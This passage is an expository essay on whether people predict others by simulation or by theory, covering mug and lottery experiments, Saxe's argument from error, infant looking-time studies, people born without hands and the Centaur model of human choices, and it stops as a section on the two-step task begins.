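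Researchers can also compare individuals instead of diagnostic groups. In *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution*, Schuster, Fraser and colleagues (2021) found that the similarity between an observer's own movements and an animator's helped predict how accurately the observer read the animation. In a larger follow-up, *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) tested 97 people in Britain and Japan, having registered their hypotheses in advance. Non-autistic observers in Britain again did worse with autistic people's animations, but there was no such difference in Japan. The researchers suspect that the task does not transfer well between cultures, since there is some evidence that Japanese people express their feelings less through movement.

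In the same study, the differences in performance also appeared when the triangles acted out interactions that involved no particular mental state. The observers may therefore have difficulty recognising any action from an unfamiliar style of movement. A person with this difficulty could still be good at predicting someone's decisions from known beliefs and desires.

### Mispredicting people who are just like oneself

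People can be wrong about their own choices, even ones they are about to make. In *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) describe an experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler in which students underestimated their own selling price for a mug. The students examined a mug with their university's logo on it, and about half of them imagined owning it and predicted the price at which they would give it up. Then every student received a mug and made the choice for real. In one group, the students who made predictions expected to sell for $3.73 on average but then held out for $5.40. Those who had made no prediction held out for $6.46, so predicting may have lowered the price the others later asked. If so, the real error was larger than $1.67.

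The predictor and the target here were the same person only minutes apart, and the predictor had already held the mug. Nichols and colleagues conclude that the students used a theory of how people behave, and that this theory contains nothing about the effect of ownership. A simulation theorist could reply that imagining ownership doesn't produce the attachment that real ownership does. Nichols and colleagues object that if pretence fails in such a simple case, it is hard to see how it could explain why people generally predict one another so well. This objection isn't decisive, because pretence could work well for reasoning from beliefs and badly for producing feelings, and many everyday predictions depend mostly on beliefs.

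The mug experiment is one of many in which people fail to foresee a quirk in their own behaviour. In 1992, Stich and Nichols used such cases to argue against simulation. If a quirk affects how everybody decides, a predictor who simulates should reproduce it without knowing about it, because his own decision process has the same quirk. A predictor who uses a theory will miss it unless the theory includes it. In one such case, shoppers who compared identical garments in a row strongly preferred the ones on the right. When researchers asked whether position had influenced them, almost all the shoppers denied it, and few people who hear about the set-up expect the result.

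Stich and Nichols's best-known example is an office lottery with $1 tickets, from a study by the psychologist Ellen Langer. Some buyers were handed a ticket by the seller, and others chose their own. When the seller later tried to buy the tickets back, buyers who had been handed one asked for $1.96 on average, while those who had chosen asked for $8.67. Stich described the situation to large classes of students, and almost none predicted the difference.

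A short description may leave out whatever causes the effect, so Nichols, Stich and two colleagues ran the lottery again and filmed it. Observers watched a buyer get a ticket, fill in a grammar test and name a selling price, which the film did not reveal. As before, buyers who chose their tickets asked for more, and the observers failed to predict it. Kühberger, Perner and colleagues then ran four experiments under similar conditions and did not find the original effect in any of them (*Choice or No Choice*, 1995). They concluded that the effect depends on an unknown combination of factors, and that researchers can't use it to measure the accuracy of simulation until they understand it better.

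In their reply, Nichols and colleagues point out that the failed experiments took place in Austria and the successful ones in America, where people may value personal choice more. They also argue that the effect doesn't have to be easy to reproduce. Whatever caused the buyers in their own experiment to ask for different prices was on the film, so observers who simulated should have predicted the same difference.

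This argument works only if something in the situation caused the difference. If the people who chose their tickets happened to be those who would have asked for high prices anyway, the film would show no cause of the difference, and even an accurate simulator would predict none, as the observers did. The failed replications therefore matter more than Nichols and colleagues allow. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) list the Austrian experiments among several signs that such effects do not always replicate. They add that people who choose a ticket may be reluctant to part with it even if they don't think it more likely to win. The mug experiment is better evidence against simulation, since many researchers have found that owners ask for more.

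### The argument from error

In the mug and lottery cases, predictors missed something about how people behave. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, looks instead at the direction of people's mistakes. She starts with a physics problem in which people draw the path of a rubber ring from the end of a spiral water slide to the pool a foot below. Many draw a path that keeps curving, although the ring will leave the slide in a straight line as seen from above. Someone who tested the problem with a small ring and a model slide might misjudge where the ring landed, but their errors would fall evenly on either side of the right answer. People who draw the curve all err in the same direction because they have a false theory of motion.

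Saxe argues that people's errors about minds also fall in one direction, and that this direction matches their beliefs about minds. If so, they are probably using those beliefs to make predictions. Her argument depends on the match, because simulation can produce errors in one direction when the predictor differs from the target. For example, a predictor who values money differently from the target could consistently overestimate the target's taste for gambling. But errors from simulation should follow the predictor's own behaviour rather than his beliefs about people.

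In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an onlooker saw a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. The experimenter moved a bead from the round dish into a bag, and only the child knew that it was green. When the experimenter asked what colour the onlooker thought it was, most children said red. A child who simulated the onlooker successfully would say that the onlooker didn't know, while one who failed to set aside her own knowledge would say green. Saxe attributes the answer "red" to a false rule in the child's theory, that people who don't know something get it wrong.

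Stich and Nichols had already described similar results from Heinz Wimmer and his colleagues. A child and another person looked into a box that held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then told one of them that a sweet had gone from the box into a bag. When the child heard this, she worked out that the bag contained a chocolate nut. When the other person heard it instead, most four-year-olds said that the other person didn't know what was in the bag. By the age of six, children generally answered correctly in both cases. This is difficult to explain by simulation, since the younger children already had the inferential ability they needed to reuse. It is easy to explain if the younger children had learned that people know what they see but not yet that people know what they infer.

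Adults often expect others to behave more rationally than they do. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, 40 people believed they were giving increasingly severe electric shocks to a student who made mistakes in a memory test, though no one received any shocks. An experimenter told them to continue, and 26 of them went on to the strongest shock on the machine. Milgram gave a detailed description of the experiment to 14 psychology students at Yale, and the most pessimistic of them thought three people in 100 would go that far.

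In other settings, adults expect too little rationality from others. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. Each expected the other to take too much credit for the good events and too little blame for the bad ones, but people claimed responsibility for both about equally. Students who didn't know the couples expected even more self-serving answers. Kruger and Gilovich called this expectation "naïve cynicism".

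Simulation theorists usually reply that these errors come from wrong inputs to the simulation. Saxe accepts this for the curse of knowledge but thinks it fails elsewhere, because they would have to explain why the inputs are too generous in some settings and too cynical in others.

### Whether a missing bias explains the errors

Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, suggest as an explanation that predictors often leave the target's biases out of the simulation because they do not share the target's emotional state. Milgram's participants had an authority standing over them. Fourteen of them laughed nervously and three had seizures. The Yale students sat calmly and thought about the description, so nothing triggered the tendency to conform that kept Milgram's participants going. Short and Riggs add that a predictor who reasons slowly and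 carefully about a decision somebody made quickly and intuitively is likely to get it wrong.

This is a plausible account of the Milgram predictions. The students might well have obeyed too if they had been in the room. Researchers could test the account by frightening the predictors. Milgram's own observers watched the sessions from a hidden position and knew every detail, yet they often could not believe what they saw. Short and Riggs reply that nobody was giving these observers orders. That is true, but the observers would have been just as surprised if they had relied on a false theory of obedience, so their disbelief does not test the account.

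Short and Riggs also discuss the finding that people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was faked, which outsiders don't expect. In the original experiment, participants kept believing they were good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Observers who watched a session through a one-way mirror also kept believing in the participant's talent. Short and Riggs take this to mean that people show the bias once they are close enough to the situation. But the observers were judging how good the participant was, not predicting what the participant would believe, so the result leaves open whether being close to the situation would have improved their predictions.

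One error that Short and Riggs consider seems to favour simulation. Lee Ross and his colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed thought that 60% of other students would agree, while those who refused thought that only 27% would. A predictor who starts from his own choice would make this mistake, but so would one who used a theory and assumed that others were like him. Short and Riggs consider simulation the simpler explanation because a simulator starts from his own beliefs without needing a rule for doing so. Some gap between the two groups' estimates is reasonable, though, since a student who knows nothing else can treat his own choice as weak evidence of what others would choose.

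The married couples are harder for Short and Riggs to explain. They point out that people claimed too much responsibility for bad events as well as good ones. This was probably because people remember their own actions more easily than their spouse's. On their account, predictors failed to simulate this effect of memory. Suppose a wife says she does 60% of the housework and starts 60% of the arguments, when the true figure for both is 50%. A husband who simulated her without the memory effect would expect her to say 50% for both. The husbands and wives in the experiment expected something more like 60% for the housework and 40% for the arguments. Leaving out a bias can't produce that pattern, which requires adding a bias that the target doesn't have.

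The added bias can't easily come from the predictor's own decision process either, because each spouse was both a predictor and a target, and their answers about themselves were not self-serving in the way they expected of each other. A much simpler explanation is that they believed people are self-serving and used that belief to predict. Kruger and Gilovich asked the students who made the same prediction for their reasons, and 83% cited people's wish to look good for at least one answer. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but the reasons these students gave match the error.

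Short and Riggs warn that a process may fit a general rule without using one. In their example, one can easily imagine how a pompous colleague would react to success. A person who knows that he flatters himself about his own chess can use this to predict the colleague's vanity about something else. The warning is fair, but if a predictor chooses what to put into the simulation because he believes somebody is vain, his forecast depends on that person being vain, much as it would if he used a theory throughout.

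Short and Riggs have a different reply to the bead experiment. To take the onlooker's point of view, the child has to ignore the fact that the bead is green. They suggest that a young child can't limit this instruction to the onlooker's knowledge and also blocks "green" as an answer, which leaves only "red". As children gain control over what they suppress, the error should disappear. This explains the answer without assuming that the child uses a false rule about ignorance. But both explanations predict the same answer, so the experiment doesn't favour either. The suggestion also doesn't explain the chocolate nuts result, where the child and the other person have the same information, so the child has nothing to suppress.

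Saxe herself describes a compromise that fits most of these results. The predictor uses a theory of mind to choose the inputs for a simulation and adjust how it runs. This explains both the generous and the cynical errors, but it gives up the main attraction of simulation, which was that it didn't need such a theory.

### Whether accurate predictions are simulations

Nichols and Stich later changed their minds about part of the argument. Saxe reports that in their 2003 book *Mindreading*, they noticed that people make few mistakes when predicting what others will infer, but many when predicting biased decisions. They proposed initially presuming that accurate predictions come from simulation and inaccurate ones do not. Saxe disagrees because a theory can be accurate too. People adopt simplified theories because they usually work, and the false theory of motion that misleads people about the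 water slide works well enough for falling apples.

An experiment with darts supports her objection. In *Evidence for dual mechanisms of action prediction dependent on acquired visual-motor experiences*, one group practised throwing, and another learned from video clips where different throws landed. Both groups became better at predicting throws. They then watched a right-handed thrower while doing a second task with their right arm. This disrupted the predictions of the people who had practised throwing, but not of those who had only studied the clips. A left-arm task disrupted neither group. The two groups therefore appear to have predicted throws by different methods, which the researchers could not have inferred from the improvement alone.

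Inaccuracy is no better as a guide to whether someone simulated. A person who simulates someone with different tastes will predict wrongly because he simulated. Nichols and Stich's presumption is most useful when predictor and target are alike and the predictor has the right inputs, but a researcher has to know a good deal about how both of them decide to know that those conditions hold.

### Brain recordings

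If people use the same process to decide for themselves and to predict others, the same parts of the brain should be active in both. *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is* (Saxe, 2009) argues that simulation theorists also need evidence that people base their judgement about the other person on the output of that shared process. A brain region could respond to somebody else's action without contributing to what the observer concludes about it.

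Saxe applies this to mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's brain that fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. In one experiment, these cells fired when a person reached behind a screen for an object, but not when the person only mimed the action, although the visible part of the movement was the same. Some researchers took this as a sign that the cells represent intentions. Saxe replies that the two cases also differed physically, because only one involved an object. She proposes a test in which a person sees an apple on a table, someone removes it while only the monkey is watching, and the person then reaches for it. The person still intends to take the apple, but Saxe expects the cells not to fire.

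The evidence about fear has a similar weakness. People with damage to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, show fewer physical signs of fear and have trouble recognising fear in faces. Their trouble with faces may not come from being unable to reproduce fear, because they can still recognise it from a person's posture or situation. One such patient also recognised it in faces as well as people without the damage once researchers told her to look at the eyes.

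Other studies deal directly with similarity, including one that Jason Mitchell, Neil Macrae and Mahzarin Banaji published in 2006. In this research, a region in the middle of the front of the brain is active when people judge their own personality and when they judge people who are similar to them or whom they know well. Some of the researchers took this as support for simulation. Saxe objects that the participants were using the region to judge whether they had a trait, which is different from having it. A person who decides that he is lazy isn't being lazy at that moment. The region may hold what people know about themselves and others like them, which is the sort of knowledge that a theory contains. To show that people reuse their own decision process to predict others, researchers would have to compare brain activity when people make a choice with activity when the same people predict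 someone else's choice.

The brain seems to track how much other people resemble oneself. *Person Knowledge Is Independently Encoded by Allocentric and Egocentric Reference Frames* reports brain recordings of 108 adults from 20 groups of acquaintances as they thought about one another and about themselves. Separate brain systems represented how each acquaintance differed from the participant and how the acquaintances differed among themselves. Someone who predicts others by simulation could use the first kind of information to decide when to trust their own reactions. But the participants were recorded while thinking about people they knew, which doesn't show whether they would use this information to predict those people.

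A predictor could also simulate first and then learn a correction from his mistakes. Farmer, Hertz and Hamilton (2019) describe an experiment in which one brain region responded to surprises about a person's own performance and another to surprises about other people's. Someone would need the second signal to correct a simulation of another person, but he would need it equally to revise a theory of her. Farmer and colleagues also note that most studies of this kind have ignored how the other person relates to the self, so these studies offer little evidence on whether the correction grows as predictor and target become less alike.

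Brain damage can show which parts of a process people need. Dana Samson and her colleagues told two patients about a man who hides a passport in a pizza box while his neighbour watches. After the neighbour leaves, the man replaces the passport with scissors. The neighbour then returns, sees the closed box and should think the passport is still inside. One patient, who had damage at the front of the brain, almost always gave answers like "scissors" in such stories, and seems to have been unable to set aside their own knowledge. The other had damage further back, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and mostly gave answers like "pizza". Both patients knew what was really in the box, so the second could form beliefs but could not work out somebody else's, despite passing other tests of self-control.

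Saxe concludes that people need a mechanism beyond their own ability to form beliefs to attribute beliefs to others, and that nobody has found evidence that this mechanism gets its input from a simulation. Simulation theorists can accept the first conclusion, because a predictor who has run a simulation must still attribute the result to someone else, and damage to that step would leave his own beliefs intact. Later recordings could provide the evidence missing in the second.

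Disrupting a process is a better test of whether people rely on it than recording it. Mulligan, Lohse and Hodges (2015), in *An action-incongruent secondary task modulates prediction accuracy in experienced performers*, asked experienced and inexperienced dart players to predict their own and other people's throws while making a conflicting movement. They found that the experienced players' accuracy depended on whether their motor system was free to respond to the throw. For decisions, researchers could change how predictors themselves choose, perhaps by rushing them, and see whether their forecasts change too. Worse forecasts would not be enough to show simulation, since a rushed predictor might also apply a theory carelessly. The forecasts would have to move towards the choices he makes himself when rushed.

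## Predicting actions one cannot perform: infants and people born without hands

Knoblich and Flach's dart players predicted their own throws slightly better than other people's, but all of them could throw. A harder test for simulation is a predictor who has never been able to make the movement. Three-month-old babies watch adults reach for things but cannot yet do it themselves, and an adult born without hands has never grasped anything with a hand. If people can predict a movement only by running their own system for controlling it, these babies should be bad at predicting reaches, and these adults should be bad at predicting hand grasps.

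### How researchers measure what infants expect

Infants can't describe their expectations, so researchers time how long they look at events. A baby watches the same event repeatedly, and each showing ends when she looks away for two seconds. Her looks get shorter as she gets used to the event. Once they are half as long as they were at the start, the researchers show her two new events in turn. Infants look longer at what is new or surprising to them, so the event she watches longer is presumably the one that differs more from what she expected. The person timing the looks sees only the baby's face and doesn't know which event she is watching.

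*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) describes a design that the psychologist Amanda Woodward published in 1998 and that many studies have copied. An infant watches a person repeatedly reach for one of two toys, such as a teddy bear rather than a ball. The toys then swap places. In one event, the person reaches to the same place as before and so gets the other toy. In the other, she reaches to a new place for the same toy. Woodward's six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the person reached for the other toy, so they seem to have noticed her goal as well as how her arm moved.

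A baby who looks longer at one event than another can tell them apart, but she may not have predicted either. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff add in *Advances in understanding the perception-production link*, a review of 25 years of research, that psychologists disagree about how much thought lies behind these looks. Some experiments therefore measure whether the baby looks at an object before the other person's hand reaches it. This anticipatory look is closer to what we ordinarily mean by a prediction.

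### Shapes, boxes and impossible arms

*Goals and Targets* (Butterfill, 2021) describes a 1995 experiment by György Gergely and his colleagues. Twelve-month-olds watched a film in which a small ball jumped over a barrier and stopped beside a larger ball. The barrier was then removed, and some infants saw the small ball go straight to the larger one while others saw it jump as before. Infants looked longer at the jump, even though the straight path was the newer movement. They apparently expected the ball to take the efficient route to its goal once nothing was in the way. Later experiments found the same at nine months and at six and a half months.

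Infants apply this expectation to objects as well as people. Csibra and Gergely write in *Teleological understanding of actions* that infants attribute goals to puppets, robots and flat shapes on a screen, and at six and a half months to a moving box. They do this even if they haven't seen the thing start moving by itself. It seems to matter more that its behaviour varies, as if it had a choice. When infants predict a path, they consider the effort of squeezing through a narrow gap as well as the distance. One-year-olds who see something jump behind a screen also infer that the screen hides a barrier.

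A ball has no limbs, so an infant can't predict its movements by matching them to her own. But she could imagine getting to the larger ball herself. Many twelve-month-olds can crawl, and they know from experience that going straight is easier than climbing over something. The experiment is therefore evidence against infants simulating the ball's movements, but not against their using their own sense of which route is easy.

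*Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions* (Southgate, Johnson and Csibra, 2008) reports that infants treated arm movements no human body could make as directed at a goal, as long as the movements were physically efficient. Csibra and Gergely attribute this mistake to ignorance. Infants can judge the length of a path and count the steps in an action before they know how arms bend, so they may expect a person to do something impossible because it looks efficient. A predictor who ran an accurate model of her own arm would not make this mistake. But a baby who has little control over her arm may lack an accurate model of it, and could then make the same mistake by simulating.

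### Reaches that three-month-olds cannot make

Younger infants provide a clearer test because they have hardly any experience of reaching objects themselves. *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019) reports five experiments with 152 three-month-olds. In the most informative one, 40 infants watched a person reach in a curve and touch a ball, which lit up. For half of them, a barrier in the way made the curve necessary. The other half saw the same arm movements, but with the barrier behind the ball.

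The researchers then removed the barrier. Infants who had seen it in the way looked longer when the person still reached in a curve (15.4 seconds on average) than when she reached straight for the ball (12.4 seconds). The other infants looked slightly longer at the straight reach (10.1 seconds against 8.8). The first group can't just have found curved reaches odd, because the second group saw the same ones. But the preference disappeared when the hand stopped just short of the ball and the light came on half a second later. When the person picked up the ball instead of lighting it, the results were weak and inconsistent. So three-month-olds seem to expect efficient reaching mainly when they can see that the reach has an effect.

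Woo and colleagues asked whether infants of the same age can work out what a particular person is reaching for. They tested 20 infants in the first experiment and 24 in each of the others. Most infants in the fourth experiment also took part in the fifth. The objects changed colour whenever the person touched one. The table gives the average looking times in the test.

| What the infants saw before the test | Person touches a different object | Person touches an object in a different place |
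|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one object, always in the same place | 22.0 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| Reaches for one object in two places | 13.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Reaches to one place for two objects | 7.3 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| Reaches to one place for two objects, with new arm movements in the test | 9.3 seconds | 15.0 seconds |
| A limp hand falls on one object in two places while the person looks away | 11.4 seconds | 11.6 seconds |

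In the first experiment, the person might have wanted either the object or to touch that spot, and the infants did not favour either explanation. They looked longer at a reach for a different object when the evidence pointed to the object, and at a reach to a different place when it pointed to the place. The fourth experiment shows that they were not just following the path of the arm, and the fifth that they were not just noting which object changed colour. The infants learned the person's goal from at most 14 reaches.

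These infants had never reached for and grasped an object, so they had no practised reach to use as a model. But they had three months' experience of watching adults reach for things, and may have drawn on it. The results are good evidence that infants can infer the goal of an action they can't perform, but they don't show that infants know about goals from birth.

### What practice with grasping teaches

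An older experiment suggests that practice matters a great deal. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, gave 30 three-month-olds Velcro-covered mittens, so that toys stuck to their hands when they swiped at them. Half played with the mittens for about three minutes and then watched a person in a similar mitten reach for one of two toys. The other half watched first and played afterwards. After the toys swapped places, 11 of the 15 infants who had played first looked longer when the person reached for the other toy, compared with 4 of the 15 who had watched first.

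Among the infants who played first, those who spent more time touching the toys while looking at them responded more strongly to the change of toy (correlation of 0.57). Time spent only looking at the toys made no clear difference. In later experiments that Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff review, infants who merely watched someone else use the mittens did not show the effect. This makes it unlikely that the mittens worked only by giving infants more to look at.

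On one interpretation, practice gives the infant a system for controlling grasps, which she then runs when she watches other people. But practice could also teach her facts about grasping. Sommerville and colleagues themselves suggest that the infants may have learned what mittens do to toys. Liu and colleagues point out that the effect is oddly narrow, since it appears only if the other person wears the same kind of mittens and reaches for the same toys. Yet it also extends to barriers, which were not part of the infants' practice. Trained infants expect people to stop reaching in a curve once a barrier has gone, so they must already have known something about efficient action.

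Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, reanalysed the original data from eight papers, covering 650 infants who could not yet reach. After allowing for age, infants' understanding depended most on whether the action had a visible effect on contact and whether the evidence made the person's goal clear, and less on whether the infant had practised. This fits Woo and colleagues' explanation of the mittens findings, that infants begin with no fixed idea of what reaching is for and learn through practice that it is usually for objects. If so, practice gives infants a premise for goal-based inference rather than a process to reuse.

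### Looking ahead of the hand

Motor skill seems to matter more for anticipatory looks. Butterfill describes a 2011 study by Yasuhiro Kanakogi and Shoji Itakura that compared infants' own reaching with how they watched others reach. Infants who could not yet reach did not generally look at an object before another person's hand got there, while those who could reach often did. When a mechanical claw replaced the hand, infants did not look ahead. We would expect this if infants used their own system for reaching to follow the hand, but they are also much more used to seeing hands than claws.

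Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff report a similar pattern for walking. Eighteen-month-olds correctly anticipated when a toddler who went behind a screen would reappear, whether the toddler was crawling or walking. Fourteen-month-olds, who probably had little experience of walking, were accurate only about the crawlers. But 18-month-olds who had walked for longer or who walked better were no more accurate than the others their age, so any benefit seems to come from being able to walk at all.

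Butterfill suggests that the studies disagree partly because they measure different processes. In one, the observer's motor system works out which movements would achieve each of several possible goals, and goals whose movements don't match what she sees are ruled out. This process keeps pace with the action, so it can direct her eyes ahead of the hand, but only for actions her motor system can represent at least roughly. Another is ordinary reasoning about means and ends, which is slower but also works for balls and boxes. A third identifies only the target, the thing an action is directed at, without working out what the agent wants to do with it. Adults use something like this when they notice one circle chasing another on a screen.

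A 2012 experiment by Moritz Daum and his colleagues supports the idea that the measures differ. Children watched cartoon fish, whose swimming they were unlikely to represent in their own motor systems. Nine-month-olds looked longer when a fish changed its goal, but they looked ahead to where its usual path led. Only three-year-olds looked ahead to the goal. Looking times and anticipatory looks would therefore have led researchers to opposite conclusions about whether nine-month-olds understood the fish's goal.

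Butterfill guesses that before nine months infants track goals only with their motor systems, and that when they seem to do more, they are only tracking targets. He admits that the experiments with barriers are hard to reconcile with this idea. Adults detect a chase only when the chaser heads fairly directly for its target, and a ball that jumps over a barrier does not. The infants also needed to relate the route to the obstacle, and they could not do that by knowing the target alone.

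Researchers can test whether the motor system contributes by interfering with it while an infant watches. In one experiment that Butterfill describes, six-month-olds found it harder to recognise speech movements that depend on the tongue when a dummy restricted their tongue, but not when it restricted only their lips. In *Exploring 12-Month-Old Infants' Processing of Other People's Manual Actions*, Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) taped the thumbs and fingers of 48 twelve-month-olds so that they could not form a grip. The infants watched an adult's hand approach a large object and a small one, with its fingers shaped to grasp one of them. The researchers tested whether the infants would look more at the object that fitted the grip before the hand turned towards it.

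Taping the infants' hands made no difference overall, but it reduced looking at the object that fit the grip more in infants whose parents reported better fine motor skills (p = 0.017). This is weak evidence that skilled infants rely on their own hands to interpret a grip. Even with their hands free, the infants did not on average prefer the object that fit, so it is unclear how well the task measured prediction, if at all. The evidence from adults is firmer. Their eyes reach the target of someone else's grasp later than usual when their own hands are tied.

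### People born without hands

Infants who can't yet reach will soon learn to, and their motor systems may already be preparing for it, whereas people born without arms or hands will never control a hand. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports that, across eight experiments, such people perceived and predicted hand actions about as well as other people.

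Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza give more detail in a later paper, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023). Five people born without upper limbs watched films of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors. The researchers revealed the films gradually and counted how many frames each person needed to identify the action. All five did as well as people with hands.

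The results were less clear when the films showed only a few moving dots at the actor's joints. Compared with people who had hands, three of the five recognised fewer hand and arm actions than leg actions, but the other two did slightly better with hands and arms. In 2016 Vannuscorps and Caramazza took those two people as proof that vision is enough even in poor conditions. They later qualified that conclusion after finding that people born without upper limbs are less accurate with hand and arm actions than with leg actions when the image is degraded, but not when it is intact.

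They now think people normally recognise an action by matching what they see to stored descriptions of familiar actions, and use their own motor systems as a back-up when the match fails. Rehearsing a movement in the motor system may help people remember it while they work out what it is. People born without upper limbs are indeed worse at remembering hand postures, even for a few seconds. Matching to stored descriptions is closer to theory-based prediction than to simulation, since it uses knowledge about actions and doesn't require a body that could perform them.

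Defenders of simulation can reply that people born without hands use other parts of their bodies as a model. Somebody who picks up cups with her feet has a plan for picking up cups, and she could use it to interpret what a hand is doing. Butterfill mentions brain recordings which suggest that they do represent other people's grasps as if a foot or mouth were grasping. The plan might also be more abstract, and specify picking up a cup without saying which body part to use. Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands*, argue that the brain has action plans of this kind.

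Vannuscorps and Caramazza answer that a foot-based plan comes too late to explain how someone born without hands recognises a hand action. She must recognise that the hand is cutting before she can recall how she cuts with her feet. This argument is persuasive about recognition but less so about prediction. Once she knows that somebody is picking up a cup, she could use her own plan for drinking to work out what will probably happen next.

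People born with facial paralysis pose a further difficulty for the reply. Vannuscorps and Caramazza report that some of them read lips and facial expressions as well as anyone else, and it is hard to see which other body part could stand in for a face. Brain scans are also evidence against the need for a matching limb. *Large-Scale Organization of the Hand Action Observation Network* (Vannuscorps, Wurm and colleagues, 2019) found that the brain network that responds to the sight of hand actions was intact in people born without upper limbs.

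If the reply is right, a predictor who uses her feet to model a hand can simulate the action because she shares the target's goals and the order of the steps, even though she doesn't share the muscles or the nerves that control them. Researchers could test this by comparing how well she predicts hand actions that she performs with her feet, perhaps writing, and hand actions that she doesn't perform at all. If she predicted both equally well, prediction wouldn't require even an abstract plan of her own for the action.

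### When the goal does not settle the choice

In most of these experiments, the goal and the layout of the scene almost determine what the agent will do. Once the barrier is gone, for example, there is one efficient path to the larger ball. An infant who has identified the goal and applies the efficiency principle needs little else to predict the action, and the agent's tastes and habits hardly matter.

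Infants can extend this reasoning from movements to some emotional reactions. In *Preverbal infants identify emotional reactions that are incongruent with goal outcomes* (Skerry and Spelke, 2014), 64 infants of eight and ten months watched a shape with a face try to jump a barrier. When it succeeded, the infants looked longer if it cried than if it laughed. They did not clearly distinguish the two reactions when it failed. To expect laughter after success, an infant needs to know what the shape wanted and that getting it is pleasant, but nothing else about this particular shape.

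Another person's tastes are harder to predict because the scene doesn't reveal them. Skerry and Spelke describe a 1997 study by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik in which an adult showed by her expression that she liked a food, and the child could then give her some. Eighteen-month-olds used her expression to decide what to give her, but fourteen-month-olds gave her the food they preferred themselves. This fits the equivalence assumption, though Skerry and Spelke note that the younger children may have understood her preference and been unable to set aside their own.

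Dance and ritual are hard to predict for another reason. Schachner and Carey (2013) point out that people everywhere watch such actions, which are not efficient means to any external goal. Adults who can't find such a goal conclude that the person simply wants to make those movements. That conclusion explains why the person is dancing, but it is not enough to predict the next step.

The adults born without hands also differ from their targets only in a limited way. They lack hands and the means of controlling them, but they choose between tea and coffee, or between a safe bet and a risky one, much as other people do. Their success shows that a person can predict a grasp without being able to grasp, but it does not show whether she could predict a choice without a similar way of choosing. Even people with the same bodies can mispredict choices, like the students who held the mug and misjudged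 what they would sell it for minutes later.

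## Networks trained on human choices: accuracy and tests of process

The students who misjudged their own price for a mug were predicting themselves. A neural network is much less like the people it predicts, yet networks trained on records of human choices now predict those choices better than most psychological theories do. The best known is Centaur, which *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents as able to predict behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute what this shows about how it reaches its predictions.

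### How Centaur learned and how well it predicts

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They turned 160 psychology experiments into text. Each passage gave the instructions and then one participant's whole session, with every problem, choice and result in order. The collection, called Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. Their tasks included gambling, memorising lists and learning to sort objects into categories.

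The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on this data. They kept its original weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original total. The loss counted only Centaur's predictions of the participants' choices, not its predictions of the rest of the text.

In each experiment, the researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Its average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for theories that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 64% would have a loss of 0.44, and one that gave every actual choice 57% would have a loss of 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised theory in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had such a theory for comparison.

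The comparison somewhat favours Centaur because each theory used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to predict later ones. After twenty gambles, Centaur can make different predictions for someone who avoids risks and someone who seeks them, which isn't possible for a theory that assumes everyone has the same attitude to risk. Some of the gap may therefore come from adjusting to differences between people rather than from a better account of how anyone decides.

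Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play whole sessions by itself, adding each of its choices to the text before it made the next one. This is a harder test because early mistakes can build up. In a game with two slot machines, Centaur won about as much as people did (an average of 54.1, compared with 52.8) and was about as willing to try the machine it knew less about.

In another test, Centaur was given a task that people had already done, which was to watch simple games similar to rock-paper-scissors and predict the next move. The people could predict human players but struggled when an equation generated the moves. Centaur was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% about artificial ones. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up something important for human cognition. It has certainly picked up regularities in how people play, but a system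 that had only stored common patterns of human play would show the same difference.

The researchers then tried experiments that were not in the training data. One gave a familiar game a new story about magic carpets, and another added a third option to a two-option game. Another used logic problems, a type of task they had deliberately left out of Psych-101. The table shows the average loss in each test, where lower is better.

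| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Game with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

With parameters taken from the two-option version, the theory did little better than chance in the three-option game, where guessing evenly gives a loss of 1.10. Centaur also did well in six experiments that were new to it. It can't have memorised their answers, but it may have learned patterns that many experiments share.

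### The two-step task

The game with the magic carpets is a version of the two-step task, which psychologists use to test whether people plan or repeat what has worked. In the usual version, the player chooses between two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other ship's planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player chooses between two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure change slowly during the game.

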